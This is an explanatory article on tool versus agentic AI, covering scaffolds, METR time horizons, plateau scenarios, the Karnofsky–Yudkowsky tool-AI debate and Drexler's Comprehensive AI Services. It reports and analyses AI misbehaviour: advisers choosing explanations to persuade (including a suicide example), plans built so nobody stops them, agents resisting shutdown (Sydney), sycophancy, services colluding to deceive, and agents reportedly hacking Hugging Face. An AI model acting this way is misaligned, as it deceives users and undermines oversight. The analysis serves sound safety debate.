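# Tool AI, agentic AI, and what role AI would have if progress stalled

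## What separates a tool from an agent, and what a plateau is

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that supplies information, predictions or plans and leaves every action to people. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by taking actions itself, such as running commands on a computer, sending messages or buying goods. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought the term "tool AI" into the AI safety debate by proposing that an advanced system could calculate the best action and report it to its user instead of taking it. Researchers, companies and governments have since disagreed about whether AI can remain a tool. Some think the design of the systems could keep it one, and others think law or institutions' slow adoption of new technology could. Still others expect technical progress to level off at a plateau, which would leave AI in whatever role it had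 reached by then.

### Models, training and scaffolds

A model is a neural network, a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as a paragraph of text. The function contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Developers run a training procedure that changes the weights, example by example, to improve the outputs, rather than writing the model's rules by hand.

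Training usually starts by having a language model predict the next word in a text, over billions or trillions of examples. The text already contains the right word, so each correction depends only on the difference between that word and the model's guess. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which continues a text in the manner of its training texts.

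Reinforcement learning instead rewards a system for the results of what it does. The model produces an answer or a series of steps, a person or a program scores it, and the procedure shifts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects what human raters prefer. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can supply the score, such as a test of whether the code works. The model has no fixed text to match, and training reinforces anything that scores well, whether or not the designers intended it.

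Both stages can leave a model with goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. LawZero, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this implicit agency. According to LawZero's *Goals Without Authors*, people write in pursuit of goals, so a model that imitates their writing also learns to imitate the pursuit, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for acting coherently towards an end. Other researchers describe the same behaviour as a failure to follow instructions or a failure of moral training.

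A model on its own only produces outputs, however developers train it. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools and memory and calls it repeatedly. Suppose a user asks for a bug fix. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model returns text that names a tool and gives an instruction, such as to open a certain file. The scaffold executes the instruction, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. It repeats this until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on steps. LawZero calls this kind of agency explicit because an engineer can find the loop in the code.

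A scaffold can also turn a system built purely to predict into an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an early statement of LawZero's programme, describes how a user could write software that repeatedly asks the predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, and then carries out the answers.

### Three tests behind one word

Calling something a tool can mean that a person carries out the action, that the system does not choose its outputs for their effects on the world, or that it does only one kind of job. These properties often occur together in familiar software, which is perhaps why one word came to cover them, but a system can have some of them without the others.

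The easiest criterion to check is who acts. If a system's output changes the world only through a person's actions, the system is a tool in this sense, however clever it is and however much its user relies on it.

It is harder to see from outside whether the effects of a system's outputs influence those outputs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honestly predicting what actions will bring about from making predictions in order to influence what happens. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* offers a minimal criterion, under which a system "cares" about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs in any way. Its example is a footballer at the World Cup who has to forecast the result of a match and can ensure the forecast is accurate by predicting defeat and then throwing the game. A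 system that only produces words can similarly affect the world through the people who read them.

Any useful plan takes consequences into account, so planning needs a finer distinction. Commenters under Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* worked it out with the example of a system asked how to build a sturdy bridge. The system may list plans that would give a sturdy bridge if someone built them. A second kind of system, unlike the first, chooses its output for its effects. It selects the list most likely to result in a sturdy bridge once the builders have read it, so it considers how persuasive the list is as well as the engineering.

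Scope is the number of kinds of task a system can handle. A mediocre chatbot has a wider scope than a chess program that plays far better than any human.

LawZero's own account is slightly different. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues write that agency rests on three pillars, each a matter of degree: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence.

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and execute code.
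- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it, because it favours winning over losing. A classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, lacks it if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it acquires a preference once its makers artificially give one category double weight.
- Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning.

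On this account, an entity is agentic to the extent that it scores high on intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, and removing any one of these substantially reduces the risk. A capable, goal-directed system cannot affect the world without affordances, and a capable system with vast affordances but no goals has nothing directing how it uses them. LawZero's proposed Scientist AI, a predictor trained to be indifferent to the effects of its answers, keeps the intelligence but limits affordances and goal-directedness.

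Affordances roughly match the question of who acts, and goal-directedness the question of whether effects steer the outputs. Scope has no pillar of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats a system as narrow if its makers have confined its intelligence to a small range, for instance by training it on limited data.

### Five systems compared

| System | Who carries out the action? | Does it choose outputs for their effects? | How wide is its scope? |
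|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | The driver | No | One task |
| Protein-structure predictor | The scientist | No | One science, with many uses |
| Chatbot | The user | To a degree, if training rewarded answers that raters liked | Very wide |
| Automatic trading program | The program | Yes, if its developers trained it on profit | One task |
| Coding agent | The agent | Yes, where training rewarded working code | Wide |

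The route planner is the standard example of a tool. It ranks routes by predicted travel time, and a person does the driving. Armstrong doubts that the tool approach makes a superintelligent system much safer, but grants that it seems very effective for route planning. Whether a route planner counts as a tool still depends on what the company optimises. If the company tuned the suggestions to bring more drivers past its advertisers' shops, a person would still do all the driving, but the program would be choosing routes for their effect on the driver's behaviour.

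Protein-structure predictors show how unsettled the idea of scope is. They work only on molecules, yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, as general-purpose AI because researchers can adapt such models to other tasks, including predicting how proteins interact and designing small ring-shaped proteins.

A chatbot that only converses leaves all action to its user, and in that respect it is as much a tool as the route planner. Training on human feedback makes it less clearly a tool, because such training rewards an answer for its effect on the person who rates it. LawZero attributes sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to this kind of training.

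The trading program is almost the reverse of the chatbot. It buys and sells without asking anyone and can do nothing else. A simple one may follow a hand-written rule, such as selling when a price falls below a set level, in which case it doesn't weigh consequences any more than a thermostat does. A program trained to make a profit selects its trades for their results.

Coding agents fall on the agent side in all three columns. They edit files, run programs and read the error messages, and they can take on a large share of the work that people do on a computer. But the model inside may be the same one that answers questions in a chat window. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, content processing and web access. "Tool" and "agent" describe systems, and the same model can be used in both.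 Using a model as an agent can change how it behaves as well as what it can do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same language models used as chatbots.

### Oracles, human approval and time horizons

An oracle is an AI system, possibly far more capable than people, that only answers questions. This definition leaves any further action to people, but it doesn't rule out an oracle that chooses its answers for the effects they will have. According to Bengio and colleagues, early researchers on oracles mostly imagined a superintelligence that had already been built and asked how to contain it.

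An AI system has a human in the loop when a person must approve or carry out each consequential step. This is always true of tool AI, because people take the actions. It can also be true of an agent, such as a coding agent that must get approval before it deletes a file or publishes a program. But a person who approves actions that the agent chooses and executes has less control than one who does the work, and that control weakens further as the number of approval requests grows.

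To compare agents, researchers often use the time horizon, the length of task, measured in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The research organisation METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Its staff time human experts on a set of tasks, run the AI on the same tasks, and fit a curve for the chance of success against the length of the task. Written out, the curve has the form

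p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h the 50% time horizon and β a number that sets how steeply success falls off. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter, often by a great deal: in late 2025 the best systems reached 50% on software tasks of a little over two hours and 80% only on tasks of about 25 minutes, by the figures in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

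METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work unattended, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, not the odds on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are those of a competent newcomer, not someone who already knows the project. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current set of tasks.

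### What counts as a plateau

A plateau is a period in which the abilities of the best AI systems stop improving, or nearly stop. A stagnation scenario is a detailed description of a future in which that happens. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published one called "Progress Stalls" in *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026). In that scenario, AI capabilities in 2030 are largely the same as in 2025.

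The OECD distinguishes a plateau from a slowdown. In its slowdown scenario, "Progress Slows", AI keeps improving in smaller steps and by 2030 can do computer tasks that take a person hours to days. The OECD compares a plateau to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots. It compares a slowdown to antibiotic discovery, which continued at a lower rate after its golden era of the 1940s to 1960s.

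Plateaus also differ in how long they last. Aircraft speed has stayed level for more than sixty years, while AI research recovered from both of its "winters", in the 1970s and from the late 1980s, when results disappointed and funding fell. During a plateau, nobody can tell from the curve how long it will last, because a two-year pause looks the same as the start of a permanent halt. A flat curve may also be an artefact of the test, because once the best agents succeed on the longest tasks in a collection, their scores can't rise further even if their abilities improve.

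The cause of a plateau is a better clue to how long it will last. A technical plateau begins when larger training runs and more reinforcement learning stop yielding gains, and it ends only with a new method. A financial plateau begins when investors withdraw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and that of the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion, so disappointing revenue could slow progress even if the methods still worked. Public caution or government policy can also halt development, deliberately or not, and a change of policy can restart it. These causes can combine, as in the "Plateau" scenario of the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, where a shortage of training data limits progress while American investment stalls. The OECD also allows for a technical halt despite high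 investment.

A plateau concerns the abilities of the best systems, not how people use them. Companies can keep building products on a model that no longer improves. In *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a planning document for British ministries, the Government Office for Science expects that new ways of integrating AI could still improve capabilities during a significant slowdown. Weaker systems can also catch up, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A plateau is compatible with both tools and agents. The OECD describes two variants of its stalled future, one with narrow tools for fields such as medical diagnosis and theorem proving, and the other with simple agents that handle routine computer tasks by themselves.

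The level at which a plateau starts matters as much as the shape of the curve. As of December 2026, the leading models already work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The OECD's stalled scenario assumed a 50% time horizon of four hours for software engineering in 2030, but the Government Office for Science puts the horizon at 12 hours for February 2026.

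## An AI that works out a plan and leaves the acting to people

Karnofsky (2012) made his case for tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that donors kept asking GiveWell to evaluate. The institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was a small research group that wanted to make a future superintelligent AI "friendly". It expected such an AI to be an agent with a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, and to act to get the highest score it could. Karnofsky objected that the institute had neglected a safer design, which ordinary software already used.

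Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The user can then print the route, send it to a phone, or change the settings to get a different one. Karnofsky saw no single quantity that the program maximised, and so no reason for it to trick him. He thought the same of Google Search, Siri and Watson, IBM's quiz program. Watson spoke its answers on *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well list its top candidates with a score for each.

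As Karnofsky defined them, a tool and an agent both start by calculating the action A that would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool displays A in a user-friendly way, along with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that would also score well. Karnofsky believed that programmers could separate the calculation from the step after it in "most/all modern software", and so could choose to display the result. He also suspected, without being highly confident, that intelligence itself involves listing and scoring options before acting on any of them.

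His claim about deception depends on the same separation. The tool is instructed to find the action that would produce a high P and then describe it, but not to bring about a high P itself. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to deceive people intentionally. He contrasted it with the oracles the institute had discussed, which he understood as agents with their own goals, trapped in a box.

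Karnofsky concluded that a tool should be the "default picture" of how a highly capable AI would work, and he answered three objections. Some people argued that an AI would have to act in order to gather data. He replied that the tool's data set can stay fixed and the tool can recommend collecting more, with people dropping review steps after they prove unnecessary. Others expected an AI that improves itself to become an agent, but he thought a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and produce a better tool. Others feared that someone would build an agent to gain power. He answered that such a person would ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security against reckless builders.

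### The pseudocode

Karnofsky had already debated the idea with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, in a phone call and six weeks of emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). On 18 May 2011 Karnofsky sent him a sketch of a "Google Maps AGI" in pseudocode, an outline of a program that a computer can't run as written. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a computer far more intelligent than people in every relevant way. The sketch is as follows, with its dollar signs removed.

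1. `utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input())`: The program reads the user's request and turns it into a scoring rule. Karnofsky assumed that it would understand requests about as well as a person does.
2. `foreach action in all_possible_actions`: It goes through a fixed list of actions, one at a time.
3. `action_outcome = prediction_function(action, data)`: It predicts what the action would lead to, using a fixed data set larger than any human could process.
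4. `utility = utility_function(action_outcome)`: It scores the predicted outcome.
5. `if (utility > leading_utility)`: If the score beats the best so far, the program stores the new score and the new action.
6. `report(leading_action)`: When the list is finished, it displays the winning action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

In mathematical notation, the program finds

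a* = argmax over a in A of U(f(a, D)),

where A is the list of actions, f the prediction function and U the scoring rule, and "argmax" means the action with the highest score. It then reports a*. An agent would differ only in the last line, where it would execute a*.

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. When he asked Tallinn which function caused concern, Tallinn named prediction. Predicting the world better than people can would take most of the intelligence of an AGI, so Tallinn thought the word "predict" hid all the potential problems. For example, a system working on a very hard question might take over more computers to find the answer. Karnofsky replied that people estimate the consequences of actions without performing them, and that he couldn't see how a formula applied to data would interfere with the world.

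Tallinn also worried that someone could add a trivial "master" program that would query the predictor repeatedly and carry out the answers. His example was a program that asks which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky conceded that such a loop would probably be easy to add. He called the system "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get anything the user wanted, but he was more afraid of a person using it to gain control of the world than of the loop. He expected people to wait until they were very confident it was safe before connecting the system to anything that could act.

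Tallinn and Karnofsky did not agree. Tallinn put the chance that the first AGI would be a tool of this kind, have no side effects and never be used to build another kind of AGI at below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky thought they disagreed more about how people would behave and how to handle uncertainty than about computer science.

### Four unexplained components

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, wrote the main response, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He called four components of the pseudocode "magical", a term of art for a part whose workings nobody has yet described. The program needs a way to understand what the user wants, a model of the world that yields predictions, a planner that finds good actions without trying them all, and a way to explain the result to the user. An agent would need much of the same machinery, so Yudkowsky argued that the builders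 of a tool would face mostly the same safety problems.

The pseudocode has no real planner, because it simply tries every action. Even route planning doesn't work like that. A standard method is A* search (pronounced "A star"), which builds routes outward from the starting point and always extends the one with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n).

Here g(n) is the cost of reaching point n, and h(n) is an estimate of the cost from there to the destination, such as the straight-line distance. Routes that head the wrong way soon get a high total, so the program never follows most of them to the end. If this is too slow, a programmer can multiply h(n) by a weight w greater than 1. The search usually finishes sooner, but it may miss the best route. If h never overestimates, the route it finds costs at most w times as much as the best one.

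An AI would need such shortcuts even if its predictions were perfect. A computer can calculate exactly what any sequence of turns does to a Rubik's Cube. Yet by Yudkowsky's account, mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves every position in at most 20. Finding the shortest solution for every position was still out of reach when he wrote. So on open-ended problems, the AI's answer depends on which plans its search finds easily as well as on the scoring rule. A user can agree with the whole scoring rule and still get a poor plan because the search missed a better one.

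Yudkowsky also used the cube against Karnofsky's suggestion that the predictor might run a copy of the human method on faster hardware. People found the 20-move solutions by studying the structure of the problem and writing programs that worked quite differently from a brain, not by ordinary human planning. A tool that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own code, so it would be much more powerful than the word "predictor" suggests.

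Yudkowsky also disputed the claim about ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory without a user's approval, and cars adjust their fuel mix and stability control without the driver's input. Factory robots move on their own, and high-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds. People mostly notice the software that interacts with them, but he thought most code acts without human approval, because human advice would take too much time or effort to get, or would add too little. These examples refute the idea that software normally runs as a tool, but not Karnofsky's claim that it could. A car could display the recommended braking on the dashboard, although the driver might not read it in time to avoid a crash.

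### Advice that nobody can check

Explaining an answer becomes harder as the system gets better than its user. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but the full reason would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If an oracle recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might have to take the answer on faith, because they could not verify by their own reasoning even that the protein would fold into the predicted shape.

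People can test some of an AI's answers without understanding them. A laboratory can make a protein the AI proposes, a driver soon learns whether a route was slow, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line. Testing helps little with a plan that can only happen once, such as a new constitution or a response to a war, because people see the results only after they have carried it out.

For such plans, people have to rely on the system's own summary. Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, called the ability to summarise "nearly the entirety of the problem". The best plan for curing disease would be a long series of steps, such as funding a certain laboratory or emailing a certain politician, and the reader could not tell from the steps where they led. People could not improve the summaries by having the AI offer several and choosing the best, because they wouldn't understand the plan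 being summarised. Armstrong thought toy problems and spot checks would help only a little.

Karnofsky had a more transparent system in mind, and one of Armstrong's commenters made the same point. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the winner of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. The winning program blended 107 algorithms, so it was hard to say why it recommended any particular film. Karnofsky guessed that its makers did have good ways to find out, but neither he nor Yudkowsky settled the question.

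These difficulties can arise even if the AI is honest. A patient who can't follow a surgeon's reasoning is in much the same position, but can ask a second surgeon of similar ability. If an AI is far more capable than any person, its user could get a comparable second opinion only from another AI.

### When the explanation is chosen for its effect

One remedy is to make understandable explanations part of what the system optimises. Yudkowsky warned that other things would then go wrong, and borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that there is no cure, that the user will soon die, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The user despairs and dies by suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct.

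The program in the pseudocode would not work this way, because it chooses an action first and describes it afterwards. The program in the example chooses the description:

r* = argmax over r in R of U(g(r, D)),

where R is the set of possible reports and g predicts what will happen once the user has read r. With g in place of f, the system has a use for persuasion. Changing what U rewards only changes the kind of failure. If U rewards good outcomes regardless of accuracy, the system may tell the user something false that leads to one. If it rewards the user's happiness, the system may recommend drugs.

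Armstrong's fear of seductive plans also depends on the second formula. People would soon abandon a plan to murder certain people one by one, so a system that predicts its readers' behaviour would instead choose a plan that nobody would want to stop until it was too late. Karnofsky's program scores each action as if someone had carried it out. It might rank the murders first, but the user would see them on the list and refuse to carry them out.

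In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky proposed a way to keep persuasion out of the program's output. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical specification of an ideal agent. A program would compute AIXI's best policy but contain no instructions for carrying it out. A fixed procedure with no utility function would print the policy in readable form, and another would answer questions about the policy's effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, then implement the policy by other means.

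Yudkowsky answered that AIXI was a bad candidate because it predicts only its own sense data and may represent the world in any form, so a printing procedure might have nothing to translate into human terms. Any AI would also face the problem of what to include in a report, since every action has countless effects and a report can mention only a few. Suppose there are two ways to get someone's grandmother out of a burning house, and one of them destroys her music collection. An AI that doesn't know people value music may not mention the loss, even if it isn't trying to hide it.

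LawZero's proposed training aims to remove the motive to persuade. Removing it would therefore deal with the disease example and the seductive plans. It would not help when a search overlooks the best option, nobody can verify an answer or a report omits what matters, all of which can happen with any adviser. It might even make misuse easier, since Tallinn's master program and Karnofsky's would-be world ruler would both benefit from a predictor that always answers accurately.

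### How the predictions turned out

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) said he had come to take the risks of advanced AI more seriously. He gave his reasons in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He wrote that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. It also seemed extremely hard to make reinforcement learning or deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, as transparent as he had hoped. He still thought the tool approach had some potential.

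On 8 April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum which side had predicted better. JP Addison replied that both sides had been "fairly wrong", because AI was more general than supporters of tool AI had expected but also "extremely non-agentic". Another commenter, Habryka, disagreed with that description because the models were predicting the words of humans, who are agents. Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot, had tried to persuade users not to let anyone shut it down. On the LessWrong copy of the post, one reader credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing generative AI, but thought that the writer Gwern Branwen, who had argued that economic pressure favours agents, was winning in the end.

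Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the *AI 2027* forecast, wrote on 10 April 2023 that he would count himself "very wrong" if, five years later, in April 2028, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete, could not take long series of actions without humans in the loop and could not learn while in use. He made an exception in case people had coordinated to slow down the development of agents. The interviewer in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) judged an earlier set of his predictions "frighteningly accurate".

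Kokotajlo has in effect passed it 16 months early, since he would lose only if all the conditions held and at least two have already failed. The leading models now complete day-long software tasks as agents, and some run without a person approving each step. Wiblin (2026) describes a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, although models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. The programmer Simon Willison relays a developer's account of Spawn, a game whose users type in what they want to appear. A swarm of agents changes its live code and releases new versions every hour, at a cost of more than $3 million a month. It is less clear whether models learn online, since an agent that consults stored notes has not changed its weights.

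That also makes it a lenient test. It doesn't settle his stronger claim, in the same comment, that AI was heading towards "pretty much exactly" the agents MIRI had feared.

The predictions of 2011 and 2012 have a mixed record. Karnofsky's default picture fit the first popular chatbots, which answered questions and left the acting to people, but it doesn't describe the leading systems of December 2026. He was right that developers can separate planning from execution, since removing the tools from an agent's scaffold leaves a system that only advises. Planning and explaining have proved much harder to separate. A language model has no distinct `prediction_function` and `report`. One network produces both the plan and the explanation, and training on human feedback rewards explanations that please readers. Karnofsky's argument that a tool has no reason to deceive assumed a fixed display, which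 a language model lacks.

Scaffolds have turned Tallinn's master program into an ordinary product. According to Willison (2026), in February the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described "Claws", a type of personal assistant program, as another layer on top of agents, handling scheduling and persistence. Either developers did not wait for the great confidence in safety that Karnofsky expected, or their confidence was misplaced. After recording his episode in July 2026, Wiblin added a note that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

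Yudkowsky was right that the reasoning of capable systems would be hard to read and that tools were not the obvious path. But understanding what a user wants proved easier than his reply suggested. MIRI's standard illustration was an enchanted broom that, when told to fill a cauldron, floods the room to make as sure as possible that the cauldron is full. A commenter on the LessWrong copy pointed out that ChatGPT already handled most requests with common sense, and another attributed this to its training on human text. The first commenter added that deception and power-seeking remained valid concerns, because a system can understand a request and still pursue something else.

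## Many narrow AI services in place of one general agent

The argument over tool AI was about whether one very capable program should act or only advise. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that advanced AI had to be one program. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a growing stock of AI products, each built for a particular task, that together could do everything people expected of a general AI. He called this model Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

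The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), defined a service as something that does a limited task with limited resources in a limited time. Drexler's favourite example is translation. An excellent translator may need to know a lot about history, chemistry and psychology, but it only turns one text into another and then stops. So a service can have broad knowledge as long as its task is narrow. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2019), compared services to machines. The human body can run, lift and fight, but people built the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each does its own job better than the body can.

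Unlike Karnofsky's tool AI, some CAIS services act on their own. A self-driving car steers without a person approving each move, but it counts as a service because its task ends at the destination its passenger chose. Drexler wanted AI systems to be narrow, but they could be agents within those limits.

### How the whole set becomes general

A collection of narrow products would seem to fail at any task for which nobody has built a product. Drexler's answer is that building a new service is also a task, which other services can perform:

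1. A customer describes a need. One service interprets the request, using a model of what people usually approve of, and asks about anything unclear.
2. Other services suggest ways to meet the need, such as training a new system or combining existing ones.
3. Development services build the new system and test it, while separate services look for flaws.
4. The developer releases a fixed version, which does its job without changing itself.
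5. Monitoring services collect errors and complaints, and the developer uses them to improve the next version.

The ability to take on any new task therefore belongs to the set of services as a whole. Drexler wrote that the "C" in CAIS (Comprehensive AI Services) is in effect the "G" in AGI. The translation service never learns to design aircraft, and the services that build an aircraft-design service need not design aircraft themselves.

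People learn by doing, but Drexler pointed out that software can keep learning separate from performing, so an AI need not change as it works. If N self-driving cars send their data to one development centre, the centre gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time a single car would need, and each car bears 1/N of the training cost. If the developer fixes every new kind of error promptly, any particular car's chance of running into a given error is at most about 1/N.

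AI research can be automated in the same way, because it also consists of separate tasks, such as designing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and laying out chips. By 2017 researchers had already used AI to search for better network designs and training algorithms, though people still defined what to search. Drexler reasoned that if AI can eventually do any human task, it can do the remaining research tasks too. Better components would then speed up the search for further improvements. This could lead to an "intelligence explosion", extremely fast progress in AI, without any program rewriting itself.

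Drexler thought people could control this process without slowing it down. They would set its aims and monitor its results but not approve each experiment. He considered this safe for basic research, which produces algorithms and components and does not have to affect the outside world directly. Applications would need much closer human involvement.

### Designing and building a bridge

If a city wanted a bridge, Drexler's scheme for engineering design would divide the work roughly as follows. A conversational service discusses traffic, budget and appearance with the city's officials. Another turns their wishes into formal requirements and adds ones nobody mentioned, such as room for ships to pass. A design service then proposes bridges, a simulator tests them against wind and floods, and another program scores the results. Other services search the surviving designs for weaknesses, and a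 model of human disapproval flags any that would, for example, destroy a popular market.

The officials receive several proposals. Say design A costs $40 million, lasts 60 years and closes the river for two months. Design B costs $55 million, lasts 100 years and closes it for four months, and design C costs $60 million, lasts 90 years and closes it for five. The system can drop C, because B is better in every respect. It can't choose between A and B without knowing how the city weighs money and disruption against durability, so people choose. The system's filter is the Pareto criterion, which keeps every option that no other option beats in every respect. With this criterion, the designers don't have to write one formula for everything the city values.

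The design service could still try to sway the choice, as Yudkowsky had warned of advisers that choose their reports for effect. If p is the chance that the officials accept a proposal, such an adviser would maximise

p × E[U | the bridge is built] + (1 − p) × E[U | it is not built],

where E[U] is the expected value of the outcome, so it gains by raising p whenever it expects the bridge to be an improvement. Drexler, like Karnofsky in the pseudocode, would score each design only by E[U | the bridge is built], which doesn't contain p. But Drexler warned that competition could bring the problem back, because customers may prefer the service with the most appealing proposals to the one with the best.

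Construction would follow the same pattern. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes specialised systems that each carry out part of a chosen plan, with defined authority and resources. One service might order steel, another might schedule the cranes, and others might check the work and report problems that require changing the plan.

### Where the safety would come from

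An agent with an open-ended goal has reasons to avoid being switched off and to gather money and computers, since these help with almost any goal. A service that calculates the load on a beam and finishes within the hour gains nothing from doing either. Drexler added that pressure to make services fast and cheap also keeps them on task, because any computation spent on something else, such as planning to take over the world, is waste.

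Developers can also limit what a service knows, what it remembers and how much computing power it gets, even if they can't interpret the network inside it. They can have services check one another, with some competing to propose solutions and others competing to find faults in those solutions. The services could deceive people together only if they shared an improper goal and coordinated on it, which is difficult for systems that were trained differently, communicate little and keep no memory of earlier rounds.

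A set of narrow AI services does not need a single planner. Drexler argued that a system of competing services need not behave like one agent with one goal. Similarly, a market has no goal of its own, even though each firm in it may pursue its own profit.

He did not think this removed the danger. Criminals could use the services, companies could sell addictive ones, and combinations of services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. A service that can build anything could also build a dangerous agent. He wrote that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He hoped that very capable security services would exist before such agents did.

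Wei Dai, a commenter on Shah's summary, doubted that there would be time for that, since as soon as the services were good enough, someone could have them design an agent. He also found a gap in the argument from bounded tasks, since limits on a planning service's time and budget don't limit the effects of its plan. A service asked to cure cancer might finish on time and within its budget, and still return a plan that wipes out humanity.

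Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, replied that "cure cancer" is too broad a task for Drexler's scheme. Drexler's chapter on medical research does divide it among many services, with physicians, regulators and funders overseeing different parts. Much of the safety then depends on whoever divides up the goal. People would need to understand the problem well enough to divide it, and a service that did so would itself have a broad task.

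### Can the work be divided?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler, centred his criticism on this. Ngo (2019) agreed in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that services might replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single superhuman AI existed. After that, he expected that powerful services would be hard to make safe one by one, while weak services would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

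Ngo's example was the post he was writing. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote and draw on a wide range of other knowledge. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote essays. An AI could have internal parts, but Ngo expected training to find better ways to divide it than people could specify or even understand. If many services needed the same faculties, it would be more efficient to build them once, in one system that could pick up new tasks quickly.

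Something must also combine the services. Ngo thought an "overseer" that could assemble them for any task would need broad knowledge, superhuman planning and a long time to carry out its plans, which are the properties Drexler wanted to avoid. Companies would also have reasons to remove people. They would have little reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's strategy, for example, and the system may end up with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. By Ngo's account, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

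Shah reached a similar view from the history of machine learning. In computer vision and language processing, networks trained end to end, from raw input to final output, had overtaken systems built from hand-designed stages. He expected services to come first, because they need less computing power, and integrated systems to replace them later. Drexler answered by email that agents look simpler only because their internal parts are hidden. He is right that a general agent that designs bridges must still interpret requests, generate designs and test them, but this doesn't show that people can divide up those functions as well as training can.

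Shah later separated two questions that the debate had conflated: whether AI systems will have visible, separate parts, and whether they will pursue long-term goals. He still disagreed with Drexler about the parts but was closer to him on goals, since even an opaque, integrated system might be specialised for bounded tasks. However, he worried that training could produce goals nobody had chosen.

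Wei Dai's simplest objection was that someone could connect a service that makes plans to one that executes them, and give both access to the internet. Tallinn had made much the same point about a "master" program in 2011. Shah replied that the combined system would differ from the agent Drexler had in mind, because nobody would have trained it as a whole towards one long-term goal, and people could still read the plans that passed between its parts. Being able to read the plans is an advantage only if someone does so and can understand them.

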